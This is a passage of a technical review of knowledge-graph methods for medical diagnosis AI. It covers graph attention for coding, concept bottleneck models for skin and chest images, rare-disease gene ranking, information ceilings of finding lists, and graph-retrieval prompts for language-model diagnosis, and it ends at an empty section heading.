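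The graph for the hospital records was built from Wikipedia and the Mayo Clinic's website. GPT-4 labelled the symptoms and treatments on each disease's page, joined words into phrases such as "shortness of breath", and dropped phrases that appeared only to be ruled out. Different names for the same thing were then merged using UMLS. The resulting graph had 20,835 nodes and about 85,000 edges from diseases to symptoms and treatments. The graph for the ambulance reports was built from official emergency guidelines instead.

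To check the extraction, Ge and colleagues annotated by hand the pages for 50 diagnosis codes and all 43 protocols. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 87% and 94%. The score measures how well GPT-4 copied the sources, so a medical error copied from Wikipedia would count as correct.

A graph network with attention turns each diagnosis k into a vector D(k) that combines information from its symptoms, its treatments and its place in the coding system. A separate network turns the note into a matrix E, with one vector for each word or word fragment. The diagnosis vector then decides how much weight each word gets:

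a(k) = softmax( tanh( W E + b ) D(k) ).

As in the second line of graph attention, the softmax function makes the weights add up to 1. The model uses these weights to average the word vectors, which gives a separate summary of the note for each diagnosis, and a final layer turns the summaries into probabilities. If the asthma vector gives "wheezing" a score of 3 and "ankle" a score of 0, "wheezing" gets 95% of the weight in a note containing only those two words. The vector for a sprain might give most of the weight to "ankle" instead.

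The graph improved accuracy most for rare labels. On the 12 rarest ambulance protocols, the top guess of GatorTron, a medical language model, had a recall of 57% without the graph and 68% with it. Across all protocols, recall rose from 75% to 80%. On the rarest hospital codes, recall in the top eight guesses rose from 13% to 19%, so the model still missed about four in five of them.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the facts about symptoms and treatments. GatorTron's recall across all the hospital codes was 47.1% alone, 47.5% with attention based only on the code hierarchy, and 53.2% with the full graph. When Ge and colleagues extended the test to 6,668 codes, many of which had no facts in the graph, a smaller version of their model did no better than the best competing model.

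The system gives the user a list of predicted labels. A developer could highlight the words with the highest attention weights, but Ge and colleagues did not test such a display with clinicians. They call for research on how accuracy translates into trust. The graph would be a poor explanation for an individual patient because the network computes the diagnosis vectors from the graph alone, so they are the same for every patient and only the weights on the words change.

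Ge and colleagues read 50 of the model's errors on the ambulance reports and found that it often relied on irrelevant or secondary details. In one report, a man was struggling to breathe because his last dialysis session had removed too little fluid. The model correctly chose the protocol for a failing airway but also added the one for high blood sugar, apparently because the report mentioned his diabetes.

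### Graphs over the findings in an image

A standard concept bottleneck scores each finding separately, although findings often appear together. *DCG-Net* (Dagnaw, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds a graph between the findings and the diagnosis. Each node is a finding with a value, such as "scale: present" or "cell size: large".

The model first builds a text vector for each node by averaging over many phrasings of it, so that "erythematous" and "red lesion" are represented by the same vector. It then uses attention to collect the parts of the image that match this vector, and multiplies the result by a relevance score α between 0 and 1 to get the node's starting vector.

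The edges start from how often two values appear together in the training set, compared with chance. The measure, positive pointwise mutual information, is

PPMI(i, j) = max( 0, log [ P(i, j) / ( P(i) P(j) ) ] ).

If redness appears in 40% of images and scale in 30%, chance alone would put them together in 12%. If they actually appear together in 24%, the score is log 2. Pairs that appear together no more often than chance get 0. The model then adjusts each edge during training:

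weight(i, j) = softplus( B(i, j) ) × R(i, j) × PPMI(i, j).

B is a learned number, softplus makes it positive, and R is 0 for impossible edges, such as one between "scale: present" and "scale: absent". Because the three terms are multiplied, training can strengthen or weaken an edge but cannot create one where the PPMI is 0. The graph will therefore never link findings that belong together in medicine but rarely appeared together in the training images. The model keeps only the strongest edges from each node, runs message passing, and computes the diagnosis from the updated vectors with a weighted sum.

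On a set of skin photographs with 22 findings, DCG-Net was 83.4% accurate, compared with 78.4% for a standard concept bottleneck. Without the graph, DCG-Net was 81.7% accurate, so the graph accounts for 1.7 points of the five-point difference. The graph raised the F1 score by less, from 71.6% to 72.1%.

The explanation has three parts. The first lists the predicted diagnosis and the probability of each finding. The second ranks the findings by "contribution", which is a finding's relevance score times the probability that it is present. The third shows which other findings the graph links to the top-ranked ones.

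Although this display looks like a concept bottleneck's, the final layer does not use the probabilities shown. They come from a side branch that reads the vectors before message passing, so if a doctor corrected "scale" from 0.9 to 0, the diagnosis would not change. The contribution leaves out the weights that the final layer uses to compute the diagnosis, so a finding could rank at the top even if it counted against the diagnosis. By the final layer, the vector for "scale" also contains information from its neighbours and, like a concept embedding, can carry hidden information. Dagnaw and colleagues illustrate the explanation with one skin photograph and report no assessment by clinicians.

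GRAPE applies a similar idea to chest X-rays. For each finding, the model stores 100 learned reference vectors, called prototypes, and measures how closely each one matches the most similar patch of the X-ray. These 100 scores form the finding's starting vector in the co-occurrence graph, and a network based on graph attention computes the diagnosis.

On a tuberculosis dataset, this raised the average F1 score across three classes (healthy, tuberculosis, and sick with something else) from 0.73 to 0.87, compared with a weighted sum of the same scores. The graph, however, had nothing to do with the improvement. Khanbayov and colleagues disclose that in the version they tested, each node combines copies of its own vector instead of its neighbours' vectors. Since the attention weights add up to 1,

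Σ α(v, u) W h(v) = W h(v),

and the neighbours drop out. In the pneumonia example, the node would keep its own value whatever happened to fever, cough or rash.

Their other experiments fit this. In one run, the F1 score was 0.80 with a weighted sum, 0.87 with a small neural network that had no graph, and 0.90 with GRAPE. In a separate run, another design without a predefined graph scored 0.91 and GRAPE scored 0.90. On a second dataset with 14 findings, they replaced the graph with one that had 12 extra edges and 2 missing ones, and the score did not change. Averaged over five runs on that dataset, GRAPE did no better than the weighted sum. Without these tests, a reader would reasonably have credited the graph with the improvement.

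GRAPE's explanation for each finding is a heat map showing where the X-ray resembles that finding's prototypes. On the tuberculosis images, the hottest point fell inside the box marking the lesion about 8% of the time, compared with about 5% or 6% for a random point.

Doctors can also draw a box on the X-ray and name the finding inside it. The model warns them if a different finding matches that region better. In simulations on the tuberculosis images, the check caught 85% of wrongly labelled boxes but also flagged 16% of correct ones. When Khanbayov and colleagues reduced the false alarms to about 3%, it caught only 45% of the errors. With 14 findings and no filter on the warnings, it flagged 73% of correct boxes. No clinicians took part, and Khanbayov and colleagues leave a user study to future work.

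### Rare diseases

There are more than 7,000 rare diseases, and a hospital may never have seen a patient with a particular one. A classifier cannot learn such a disease from labelled patients, but a graph may still contain facts about it. *Few Shot Learning for Phenotype-Driven Diagnosis of Patients with Rare Genetic Diseases* (Alsentzer, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SHEPHERD, a system built for this situation. It takes a patient's findings as HPO terms and a list of the patient's mutated genes, then ranks the genes by how likely they are to be the cause.

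Its graph combines PrimeKG with facts from Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, as *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage on the performance of knowledge graph embedding models* describes. In training, a graph neural network first learns vectors for the genes, findings and diseases by predicting which of them the graph links. It then learns to use attention weights to combine the vectors of a patient's findings into one vector close to that of the gene responsible. Because there are so few real patients, most of the training used over 40,000 simulated patients, covering more than 2,000 diseases. A gene's final score combines how close its vector is to the patient's vector with how far the gene is from the patient's findings in the graph.

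Alsentzer and colleagues tested SHEPHERD on 465 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whose doctors could not diagnose them. The patients had 299 different diseases, 83% of which appeared in only one patient. None of the patients were in the training data.

| List of candidate genes | Average length | Correct gene ranked first | Correct gene further down the ranking |
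|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted by experts | 13 | 40% | 85% in the top five |
| Filtered by software | 244 | 21% | 48% in the top ten |

Random ordering would put the correct gene first in about 8% of 13-gene lists and in the top five in 38%. SHEPHERD does much better, but experts had already made the task much easier by cutting the list to 13. On the longer lists, which are closer to what a doctor would have soon after genetic sequencing, SHEPHERD ranked the correct gene outside the top ten more than half the time.

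Looking up these patients' findings directly would often fail, because on average only 28% of a patient's findings had any known association with the gene responsible. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* found a similar problem in its clinical datasets, where patients often had findings that the knowledge base did not list for their disease. Message passing can use indirect evidence instead. If a gene has no recorded link to seizures but interacts with another gene that has one, some of that information can still reach the first gene, though a false association can spread just as far.

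To help explain its output, SHEPHERD lets a doctor inspect the attention weight on each finding, look up patients with similar vectors, or see which known diseases lie closest to an unfamiliar condition. The similar patients are probably the most useful explanation, because a doctor can read their records and judge the resemblance independently. The ranking results compare SHEPHERD's output with diagnoses the Undiagnosed Diseases Network had already made, so they do not measure whether any of these explanations would help a doctor notice that the top-ranked gene is wrong.

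## How far a fixed list of findings can separate diseases

A concept model may be unable to tell two diseases apart even with a perfect encoder and a graph free of false edges. If two patients have the same findings, a model that uses only those findings must give both the same diagnosis, so if their diseases differ, it gets at least one wrong.

Take 15 skin lesions, with invented numbers. Ten share the list "plaque, redness, scale" (a plaque is a broad raised patch). Six of the ten are psoriasis, three are eczema and one is cutaneous lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells in the skin. The other five lesions share a different list, and all five are ringworm. A model can do no better than guess psoriasis for the ten and ringworm for the five, which makes 11 of 15 correct (73%). This limit is the *information ceiling*. If n(v, d) is the number of lesions with list v and disease d, and N is the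 total number of lesions,

ceiling = (1 / N) × Σ_v max_d n(v, d).

The calculation already assumes that every finding is correct, so neither a better encoder nor a doctor's interventions can raise the ceiling. It also assumes that each finding is either present or absent, so a model with graded scores can exceed the ceiling through leakage.

Balanced accuracy also has a ceiling. Guessing psoriasis for the ten lesions gives a recall of 100% for psoriasis and ringworm and 0% for eczema and lymphoma, an average of 50%. Guessing lymphoma for all ten also gives 50%, but then only 6 of the 15 lesions are diagnosed correctly. A model trained to do well on balanced accuracy can therefore get many common diagnoses wrong to get a few rare ones right.

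The ceiling limits the model's first guess, but a differential can list several diagnoses. Ranking psoriasis, eczema and lymphoma in that order covers all ten patients. A system could also show the doctor the split of six, three and one, so she would know that the findings cannot rule out lymphoma and that a biopsy might be worthwhile.

### The ceiling for 113 skin diseases

In *DermKG*, Huang, Li and Lin (2026) calculated the ceiling for 3,230 photographs covering 113 skin diseases. The findings come from the dataset described in *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). Two dermatologists chose 48 clinical terms for describing skin, such as "plaque", "scale" and "ulcer", and one dermatologist marked which terms applied to each photograph.

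The 3,230 lesions have only 813 distinct lists of findings. The average list has about three findings, and 11.1% of the lesions share the list "plaque" and "erythema" (redness). A classifier that sees only these lists can name the correct disease for at most 38.9% of the lesions. It can sort at most 77.6% correctly into nine categories, such as inflammatory conditions or melanoma, but always guessing "inflammatory" gets 65.1%. Its balanced accuracy across the nine categories can be at most 62.3%.

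These ceilings are optimistic because Huang and colleagues calculated them on the same lesions that supplied the counts. A list of findings that appears in only one lesion therefore counts as solved, even though a model that had not been trained on that list might well get it wrong. On lesions held back for testing, their best model ranked the right disease first 19.0% of the time and in its top five 39.1% of the time.

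In DermKG's graph, 29 of the 113 diseases have the same typical findings as at least one other disease. Not all of these matches are between diseases that look alike. For example, "malignant melanoma" has the same findings as "superficial spreading melanoma", which is a common type of it, so confusing the two would rarely matter much.

Wrong labels can also make diseases look alike. The photographs come from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 images from online atlases. Nobody confirmed the diagnoses by biopsy. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025), in *CleanPatrick*, asked medically knowledgeable crowd workers to check the whole collection, and the workers judged 32% of the diagnoses clearly wrong for the image. The true rate is uncertain, because experienced dermatologists agreed with the crowd on only 67% of the labels they rechecked. The workers also found that 21% of the images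 were near-duplicates. These probably raise the ceiling, since two photographs of one lesion tend to have the same findings and diagnosis.

The labels also contain errors. Independent dermatologists agreed with 92% of SkinCon's labels on a sample of these photographs. If that figure includes findings that neither they nor SkinCon's labelers marked, it is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because someone who marked nothing would agree with about 94% of them.

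### What DermKG adds to the list

DermKG is also a knowledge graph, with 3,452 nodes and 19,365 edges. Most of the nodes are the photographs, and the other 222 include the findings, diseases, categories and diagnostic rules. An edge joins a disease to a finding if the finding is common enough among the training images of that disease. Because some diseases have only a few images, Huang and colleagues pull each estimate towards the finding's overall frequency:

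p̂(c | d) = ( n(d, c) + 5 p(c) ) / ( n(d) + 5 ).

Here n(d) is the number of images of disease d, n(d, c) is how many of them show finding c, and p(c) is the share of all images that show it. If all five images of a disease show a finding that appears in 3% of all images, the estimate is (5 + 0.15) / 10, or about 52%, instead of 100%.

Huang and colleagues also wrote 20 rules based on a dermatology textbook. Under one rule, a papule or nodule (a small or large bump) with telangiectasia (visible small blood vessels) suggests basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Another links burrows (tunnels that mites dig in the skin) to scabies. The researchers checked each rule by its *lift*, which is how many times more common the diagnosis is among lesions that match the rule than among lesions in general.

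All 20 rules had a lift of at least 2, which is high enough to count as useful, but such a rule can still be wrong most of the time. The weakest rule links an ulcerated or fungating nodule to malignant tumours of the outer skin, with a lift of 2.1. Those tumours make up about 9% of the training images, so only about 20% of the lesions that match the rule are those tumours.

The classifier, DermKG-Net, is a graph neural network that computes a vector for every finding and disease by passing messages over the graph without the photographs. To classify a lesion, it averages the vectors of the lesion's findings and adds a learned term based directly on the list, which gives a lesion vector z. It then compares z with each disease's vector H(d) and combines the results by category:

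s(d) = γ cos( z, H(d) )

s(k) = log Σ exp( s(d) ), summed over the diseases d in category k.

The cosine is highest when two vectors point the same way, and γ sets the scale. A category with two diseases that scored 3 and 2 would score 3.31. Several fairly good matches can therefore put a category first even when no single disease stands out. Training penalises errors in both the category and the disease, and penalises errors on rare categories more heavily.

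The strongest of 11 conventional models was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the findings into probabilities. DermKG-Net raised balanced accuracy from 0.257 to 0.411, about two-thirds of the ceiling, but overall accuracy fell from 0.674 to 0.519. The recall figures for each category, which show where the gains and losses were, are for the version with the full graph, whose balanced accuracy was 0.393.

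| Category | Training images | Recall, logistic regression | Recall, DermKG-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory | 1,470 | 92.4% | 60.5% |
| Malignant epidermal (outer skin) | 211 | 19.7% | 49.2% |
| Genodermatoses (inherited) | 152 | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| Benign epidermal | 142 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Benign dermal (deeper skin) | 125 | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| Melanoma | 76 | 33.3% | 47.6% |
| Benign melanocytic (moles) | 34 | 20.0% | 70.0% |
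| Cutaneous lymphoma | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Malignant dermal | 18 | 0% | 40.0% |

The test set had 647 lesions, about 420 of them inflammatory. Based on these recalls, DermKG-Net correctly classified about 37 more non-inflammatory lesions than logistic regression did, but misclassified about 134 more inflammatory ones. That could be a reasonable trade-off if false alarms are quickly rechecked and missed cancers are not. But the model still missed about half the melanomas, and the 40% figure for malignant dermal tumours is based on only about five lesions.

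The F1 score, averaged over the categories, improved by only 0.024 (95% confidence interval −0.029 to 0.080). Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 also depends on precision, which falls when a model mislabels inflammatory lesions as rare diseases.

### How little of the gain comes from the graph

Huang and colleagues also trained the same network with every edge removed. Its balanced accuracy was 0.392, compared with 0.393 for the full graph, 0.394 for a version with graph attention, and 0.411 for the best version, which has no rule edges. The network without any edges therefore achieved about seven-eighths of the best version's improvement over logistic regression. The remaining 0.019 is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% intervals run from 0.321 to 0.467 without edges and from 0.331 to 0.487 for the best version.

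Huang and colleagues credit most of the gain to the way the network scores diseases and combines them into categories. They did not test that design without the extra penalty for errors on rare categories, so the two effects are hard to separate. The penalty is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the logistic regression also gave rare classes more weight. Removing correct edges also does not show how false edges would affect the results.

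The rules may still be useful for explaining a prediction. One pyogenic granuloma, a harmless growth that bleeds easily, matched the rule for a friable (easily torn) papule or nodule. The display listed "friable" and "erythema" as the main evidence. Across the test set, 44.7% of lesions matched at least one expert or automatically mined rule.

KG-Fusion is a separate model that combines a conventional classifier, the disease profiles and the expert rules. A rule supported 37.4% of its predictions. Balanced accuracy was 0.290 for those predictions and 0.200 for the rest, so a matching rule is a mild reason for confidence. However, the model's overall balanced accuracy was 0.237 with or without the rules, so a rule can evidently match a prediction without contributing much to it. Huang and colleagues report no test of the explanations with clinicians.

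In 70.8% of the errors, a training lesion from the wrongly predicted category had exactly the same findings as the misclassified lesion. No model that used only the list of findings could have classified both lesions correctly, and a longer explanation built from the same list would not have helped the doctor either.

### A higher ceiling for melanoma

*Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro, 2026) reports the same kind of calculation for Derm7pt, a set of 1,011 lesions. Experts had described each lesion by the seven criteria of a melanoma checklist, including the pigment network, streaks and blue-white veil. The paper uses rough set theory, a branch of mathematics for objects with identical descriptions. It calls a combination of findings a profile, and a profile is inconsistent if some lesions with it are melanomas and others are not.

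Of the 305 profiles, 50 (16.4%) are inconsistent, and they cover 306 lesions. The other 705 lesions have consistent profiles, so a model could classify all of them correctly. Guessing the commoner diagnosis for each inconsistent profile gets 226 more right, which gives a ceiling of

(705 + 226) / 1,011 = 92.1%.

However, 54% of the melanomas have inconsistent profiles. In nine of the 50 inconsistent profiles, exactly half the lesions are melanomas. One of these nine combines irregular streaks, irregular dots and a blue-white veil, which are all warning signs. Two of the four lesions with this profile are melanomas.

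Nápoles and colleagues argue that any concept model scoring above 92.1% on the full dataset must be using leaked information. The limit can be higher on a small test set by chance, so a score slightly above 92.1% there would not prove leakage. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider gap on the standard bird photographs. Classifiers reach only about 37% accuracy from people's annotations of each image, while the reported accuracies of concept models are commonly over 70%, though noisy annotations may explain part of the gap.

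Much of the difference between 38.9% and 92.1% is due to the different classification tasks. Derm7pt has only two categories, melanoma and everything else, while DermKG has 113 diseases. Always answering "not melanoma" on Derm7pt is right 75.1% of the time. But even when Huang and colleagues merged DermKG's diseases into three groups (benign growths, malignant growths and everything else), the ceiling was only 82.2%.

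The findings also differ in how well they suit the task. The checklist is designed to identify melanoma, and several of its criteria distinguish regular from irregular patterns. SkinCon's findings describe skin in general, and each is either present or absent. The checklist could eliminate up to 68% of the errors made by always guessing the most common answer on Derm7pt, while SkinCon's findings could eliminate at most 36% on the nine categories.

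Annotation errors also lower the Derm7pt ceiling. Nápoles and colleagues show a melanoma and a seborrheic keratosis, a harmless warty growth, that both have only one recorded finding, hairpin-shaped blood vessels. The melanoma appears to them to have irregular pigment and irregular vessels, so its recorded findings may be wrong, though they say dermatologists should confirm this.

They recommend training on a version that leaves out all 306 conflicting lesions. Its ceiling is 100%, but it loses more than half the melanomas. A second version keeps those melanomas and drops only the conflicting lesions that are not melanoma. They report a ceiling of 83.2% for this version, but each of its profiles has a single diagnosis, so by their own formula the ceiling should also be 100%. Both versions make the benchmark cleaner by removing cases that doctors will still see. The best concept model on the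 first version diagnosed 90% of the test lesions correctly and got 70% of the findings right.

### What more information would change

Extra information can raise the ceiling but never lower it, because the model doesn't have to use the information. In the 15-lesion example, suppose all six psoriasis patches are on elbows or knees and none of the eczema or lymphoma lesions are. Adding body site then splits the ten lesions into two groups and raises the ceiling from 11 to 14 of 15. A biopsy that identified the lymphoma would raise it to 15.

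A longer list can raise the ceiling without helping to diagnose new patients. For example, adding each patient's date of birth would give almost every lesion a unique list and bring the ceiling close to 100%. Developers therefore also need to test whether a model given the longer list does better on new patients.

Knowing which parts of the body a disease affects seems to help separate similar diseases. Cipriano, Falco Neto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of erythematous-squamous dermatological diseases*, trained a model to separate six diseases, including psoriasis and two forms of dermatitis. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, describes the diseases as sharing redness and scaling "with very little differences". Using only clinical findings and history, the model was 86% accurate. Its most useful inputs were whether the disease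 affected the knees and elbows and whether it affected the scalp, while redness contributed little.

Other studies of the same 366 patients added biopsy findings seen under the microscope, and most of the results Cipriano and colleagues cite are between 94% and 97%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, one of which scored only 51%. Biopsy findings also have an advantage because doctors often rely on them to make the final diagnosis. Even so, according to the repository, these diseases also share many microscopic features.

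A patient's history can separate skin lesions that look the same. *PRISM* (Bouzon, da Rocha and colleagues, 2026) starts with the probabilities from an image model and updates them by Bayes' rule for each new fact, such as the patient's age or whether the lesion has bled. The doctor can see how much each answer changes the diagnosis. On 2,298 images of six kinds of lesion, adding history raised the best model's balanced accuracy from 67.7% to 77.2% and the share of melanomas it detected from 75% to 90%.

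General-purpose models can gain even more from a brief history. *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy* reports that adding one raised ChatGPT's accuracy on 138 picture-based internal medicine cases from 51% to 80%, and DeepSeek's from 30% to 75%. The cases come from a textbook quiz, so their histories are probably more informative than what a patient would volunteer.

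Extra information can also make a model agree less with dermatologists. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three inexpensive models on photographs that patients had taken, with and without details such as age, symptoms and duration. With the details, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed more with dermatologists on every measure, Gemini 3 Flash agreed less on every measure, and GPT-4o-mini had mixed results. The sample had only 78 cases, and they were harder than average. A dermatologist's first choice matched the leading diagnosis of two colleagues only 29% of the time, so disagreement among experts is part of what limits these models.

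More detailed concepts would also separate diseases that share a list of findings, but experts would have to relabel every training image. An encoder also needs enough examples of each finding. Daneshjou and colleagues found that their concept detectors stopped improving at about 50 examples, and 26 of the 48 SkinCon findings appear in fewer than 50 of the Fitzpatrick17k photographs. Some of the rarest findings are the most telling, such as burrows, which point strongly to scabies but appear in only five photographs. An encoder could hardly learn to recognise burrows from so few images, but a doctor who sees one can enter it herself, and a written rule can then connect it to scabies without training images.

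## Retrieved graph paths as reasons for a language model's diagnosis

A language model can read a whole clinical note, so it does not depend on a fixed list of findings. It can write out reasons for its diagnosis, but a doctor cannot tell from the text whether the model used them. Some developers therefore look up relevant facts first and add them to the model's prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. When the facts come from a knowledge graph, each one is a short path from a finding towards a disease, and the doctor can check every step. The paths might make the diagnosis more accurate and might also show why the model made it, but these two claims need separate evidence.

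### How DR.KNOWS chooses its paths

Hospital doctors write a daily progress note for each patient. The note records what the patient reports, measurements and test results, and the doctor's overall assessment, and it ends with a plan that lists each current problem and its treatment. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DR.KNOWS, a system designed to help a language model predict the diagnoses in the plan from the earlier parts of the note.

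One example is a patient with a fever, a cough and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). DR.KNOWS first runs programs that match words in the patient's note to UMLS concepts. It then fetches each concept's neighbours from a graph of UMLS relations. UMLS has 270 types of relation, and a physician chose the 107 most relevant to diagnosis, such as "causative agent of".

Next, the system turns each concept's names into a vector and updates that vector by message passing. Some concepts matter less than others. For example, "Recent" is a UMLS concept, but its neighbours seldom help with a diagnosis.

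The system then scores how relevant each path is to this patient. One version compares a vector for the note, x, with a vector for the path, p, by joining four vectors end to end:

H = [ x ; p ; x − p ; x ⊙ p ].

The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Suppose the vectors had only two entries, one for infection and one for injury, and the note was (1, 0). A path to pneumonia, also (1, 0), gives a difference of (0, 0) and a product of (1, 0), so the two match. A path to a broken rib, (0, 1), gives a difference of (1, −1) and a product of (0, 0). The system makes the same comparison with a vector for the extracted concepts, v, and an attention network turns the results into a score. A second version learns directly how the three vectors should combine:

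α = Σ x_a v_b p_c W_abc, summed over the entries a, b and c,

where training sets the weights W.

DR.KNOWS keeps the N highest-scoring concepts (N was four to eight in the tests) and searches again from those. After two steps, the search in the example reaches "pneumonia and influenza" and "respiratory distress syndrome". If the system finds no suitable next diagnosis, the path ends in a loop back to the current concept. The system is trained to pick concepts that match the recorded diagnoses, and to distinguish paths that end at a correct diagnosis from paths that start at the same concept but end at a wrong one.

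Finally, DR.KNOWS writes the paths as text, with arrows between the concepts, and adds them to a prompt for the language model's top three diagnoses and its reasoning. The attention scores therefore determine which paths the language model receives, but not how it uses them.

### What the paths added

The main test used intensive-care notes from a Boston hospital, part of a set of 1,005 in which annotators had marked the diagnoses. Gao and colleagues first checked the concepts that DR.KNOWS picked, before passing them to a language model. Its F-score (F1) was 25.2, compared with 21.1 for a program that lists the medical concepts it finds in the note. DR.KNOWS had higher precision, with 19% of its suggestions correct against 14%, but it found only 37% of the correct diagnoses, while the simpler program found 57%. The test left out any diagnosis that the graph could not reach within two steps,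 so gaps in the graph did not lower its scores.

The language models then predicted diagnoses with and without the paths. For each model, the table gives the F-score from the prompt that worked best.

| Language model | Without paths | With paths |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on annotated notes | 26.2 | 27.8 |
| ChatGPT, no worked examples | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| ChatGPT, three worked examples | 21.0 | 25.3 |
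| ChatGPT, five worked examples | 21.0 | 26.0 |

The paths helped in every row, and they helped most when ChatGPT also had worked examples. But T5, a far smaller model, did as well without paths after training on annotated notes. A hospital with enough such notes might gain as much from training a model as from adding a graph.

These models are old, and the one called "ChatGPT" is GPT-3.5-Turbo, several generations behind current systems. The models also had less information than a doctor would, because Gao and colleagues left out the part of the note with vital signs and laboratory results to fit T5's length limit. A graph path might add less if the model had this information.

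Two medical professionals rated the reasoning that ChatGPT wrote for 92 notes, with and without paths. They judged the reasoning correct for 55% of the notes with paths and 50% without. Gao and colleagues report that this difference is highly significant (p < 0.001), although it amounts to five notes. The test probably used the full five-point ratings, which would pick up smaller differences than the percentages show. The raters also found omitted diagnoses in 16% of the answers with paths and 10% of those without. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), but 92 notes are too few to rule out that the paths make a model miss diagnoses.

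Some of the paths were useless or false. One led from "consulting with" to "consultation-action". Another led from "drug allergy" to an allergy to dimetindene, an antihistamine, although the patient had no known drug allergies according to the note. The first step had evidently matched the words "drug allergy" without the negation before them, and every later step relied on that error. A doctor who knew the patient would spot it at once, but a language model might repeat it.

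In the same case, DR.KNOWS also supplied a path to cirrhosis of the liver, a correct diagnosis that ChatGPT left out of its answer.

### A path beside an answer need not have caused it

A concept bottleneck model computes its diagnosis only from the concept scores, so changing a score can change the diagnosis. A retrieved path is just one part of a language model's prompt, alongside the note, and the model also learned a great deal of medicine in training. It can ignore a path, as ChatGPT did with cirrhosis, or reach the same diagnosis without it.

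If the model had named cirrhosis, the path would have been a plausible explanation, but not a faithful one if the model would have given the same answer without it. The simplest check is to delete the path and run the model again. The F-scores compare results with and without paths over many notes, so they show that the paths changed some answers, but not which ones. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a study of biomedical question answering, raises the same problem for retrieved documents. Its tests score only the final answer, which a model can get right from its own knowledge without using the documents.

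An answer can follow its sources and still be wrong. Feto, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs*, built a system that diagnoses simulated patients from changes in their blood counts. A classifier picks from 103 diseases, a search retrieves three text entries based on British clinical guidance, and GPT-4o-mini writes a differential that cites them. A second language model scored 96 of these answers from 1 to 5. The score for the diagnosis was 4.15 when the classifier was right and 3.13 when it was wrong, but the score for how well the evidence supported the answer was almost the same (3.60 and 3.63). The classifier was wrong in only eight cases, so the comparison is rough.

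The retrieved text sometimes made the written differential worse. Feto and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could override the classifier's correct diagnosis when the retrieved entries fitted another disease better. The classifier was right in 92% of the cases, but the differential mentioned the true disease in only 72%. The citations were genuine, but the collection had 19 entries for the 103 diseases, so for most patients the search could not have returned an entry written for their disease.

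### MedRAG and the features that separate similar diseases

DR.KNOWS looks for paths that fit the patient, but a finding that fits several diseases does little to distinguish them. *MedRAG* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built a graph around the differences between diseases. Its four levels are broad categories, subcategories, diseases and features. The categories group diseases that look alike, whatever their cause. For example, lumbar canal stenosis (a narrowing of the spinal canal in the lower back) and sciatica cause similar pain, but sitting usually relieves stenosis and aggravates sciatica.

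MedRAG takes the diseases and features for its graph from a hospital's own records. A language model helps sort the diseases into groups and adds features that tell similar diseases apart. These added features make the graph more useful, but they are not an independent check on a language model's diagnosis because they also come from a language model.

For a new patient, MedRAG splits the description into separate features and matches each one to similar features in the graph. Each match counts as a vote for the nearest subcategory. MedRAG retrieves the diseases in the subcategory with the most votes, along with their distinguishing features. It adds the records of similar past patients and passes everything to a language model for the diagnosis. This focuses the model on the diseases that are hardest to tell apart. But if the vote selects the wrong subcategory, the model never receives the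 features that would point to the right disease.

MedRAG can suggest follow-up questions as well. It rates how well a feature f separates diseases by

σ(f) = (n − 1) / deg(f),

where n is the number of features in the graph and deg(f) is the number of connections f has. If "pain in the lower back" connects to ten diseases and "pain gets worse when walking" to two, the second scores five times as high and makes the better question. The formula ignores how likely the patient is to have the feature, so it can favour a telling sign that almost nobody has.

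Zhao and colleagues tested MedRAG's questions by hiding the most informative features in patients' records and restoring those it asked about. Accuracy rose from 53% with all of these features hidden to 66% with none hidden. Real patients may not know the answers or may get them wrong.

The main test used records of 551 chronic pain patients from Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore, with 33 diagnoses. A tenth of the patients, about 55, were held back for testing. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, MedRAG got the exact diagnosis right for 66.0% of them, compared with 54.7% for the best of six other retrieval methods, a difference of roughly six patients. On DDXPlus, a much larger set of simulated patients, the lead was only 1.2 points.

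Zhao and colleagues also tested several language models on the pain patients, with and without the graph. The graph improved the exact diagnosis for every model, but not always the broad category.

| Language model | Exact diagnosis, without graph | Exact diagnosis, with graph | Broad category, without graph | Broad category, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22.3% | 63.5% | 60.4% | 84.6% |
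| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.4% | 66.0% | 75.5% | 79.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.3% | 50.6% | 83.0% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.6% | 60.4% | 88.7% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 73.2% | 90.6% | 91.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo got the exact diagnosis right slightly more often with the graph, but it also put about 12 more of every 100 patients in the wrong broad category. Zhao and colleagues suspect that smaller models struggle with so much detail about similar diseases.

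MedRAG's gain depends on what its graph contains, unlike the gain in GRAPE, the chest X-ray system whose graph turned out to do nothing. When Zhao and colleagues supplied facts from a randomly chosen subcategory, or no facts, exact accuracy was about 19 points lower on average than with the right facts. Removing the features that the language model had added lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Neither result shows that doctors would diagnose better with MedRAG, which Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried in a hospital.

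### Whether graph retrieval still helps newer models

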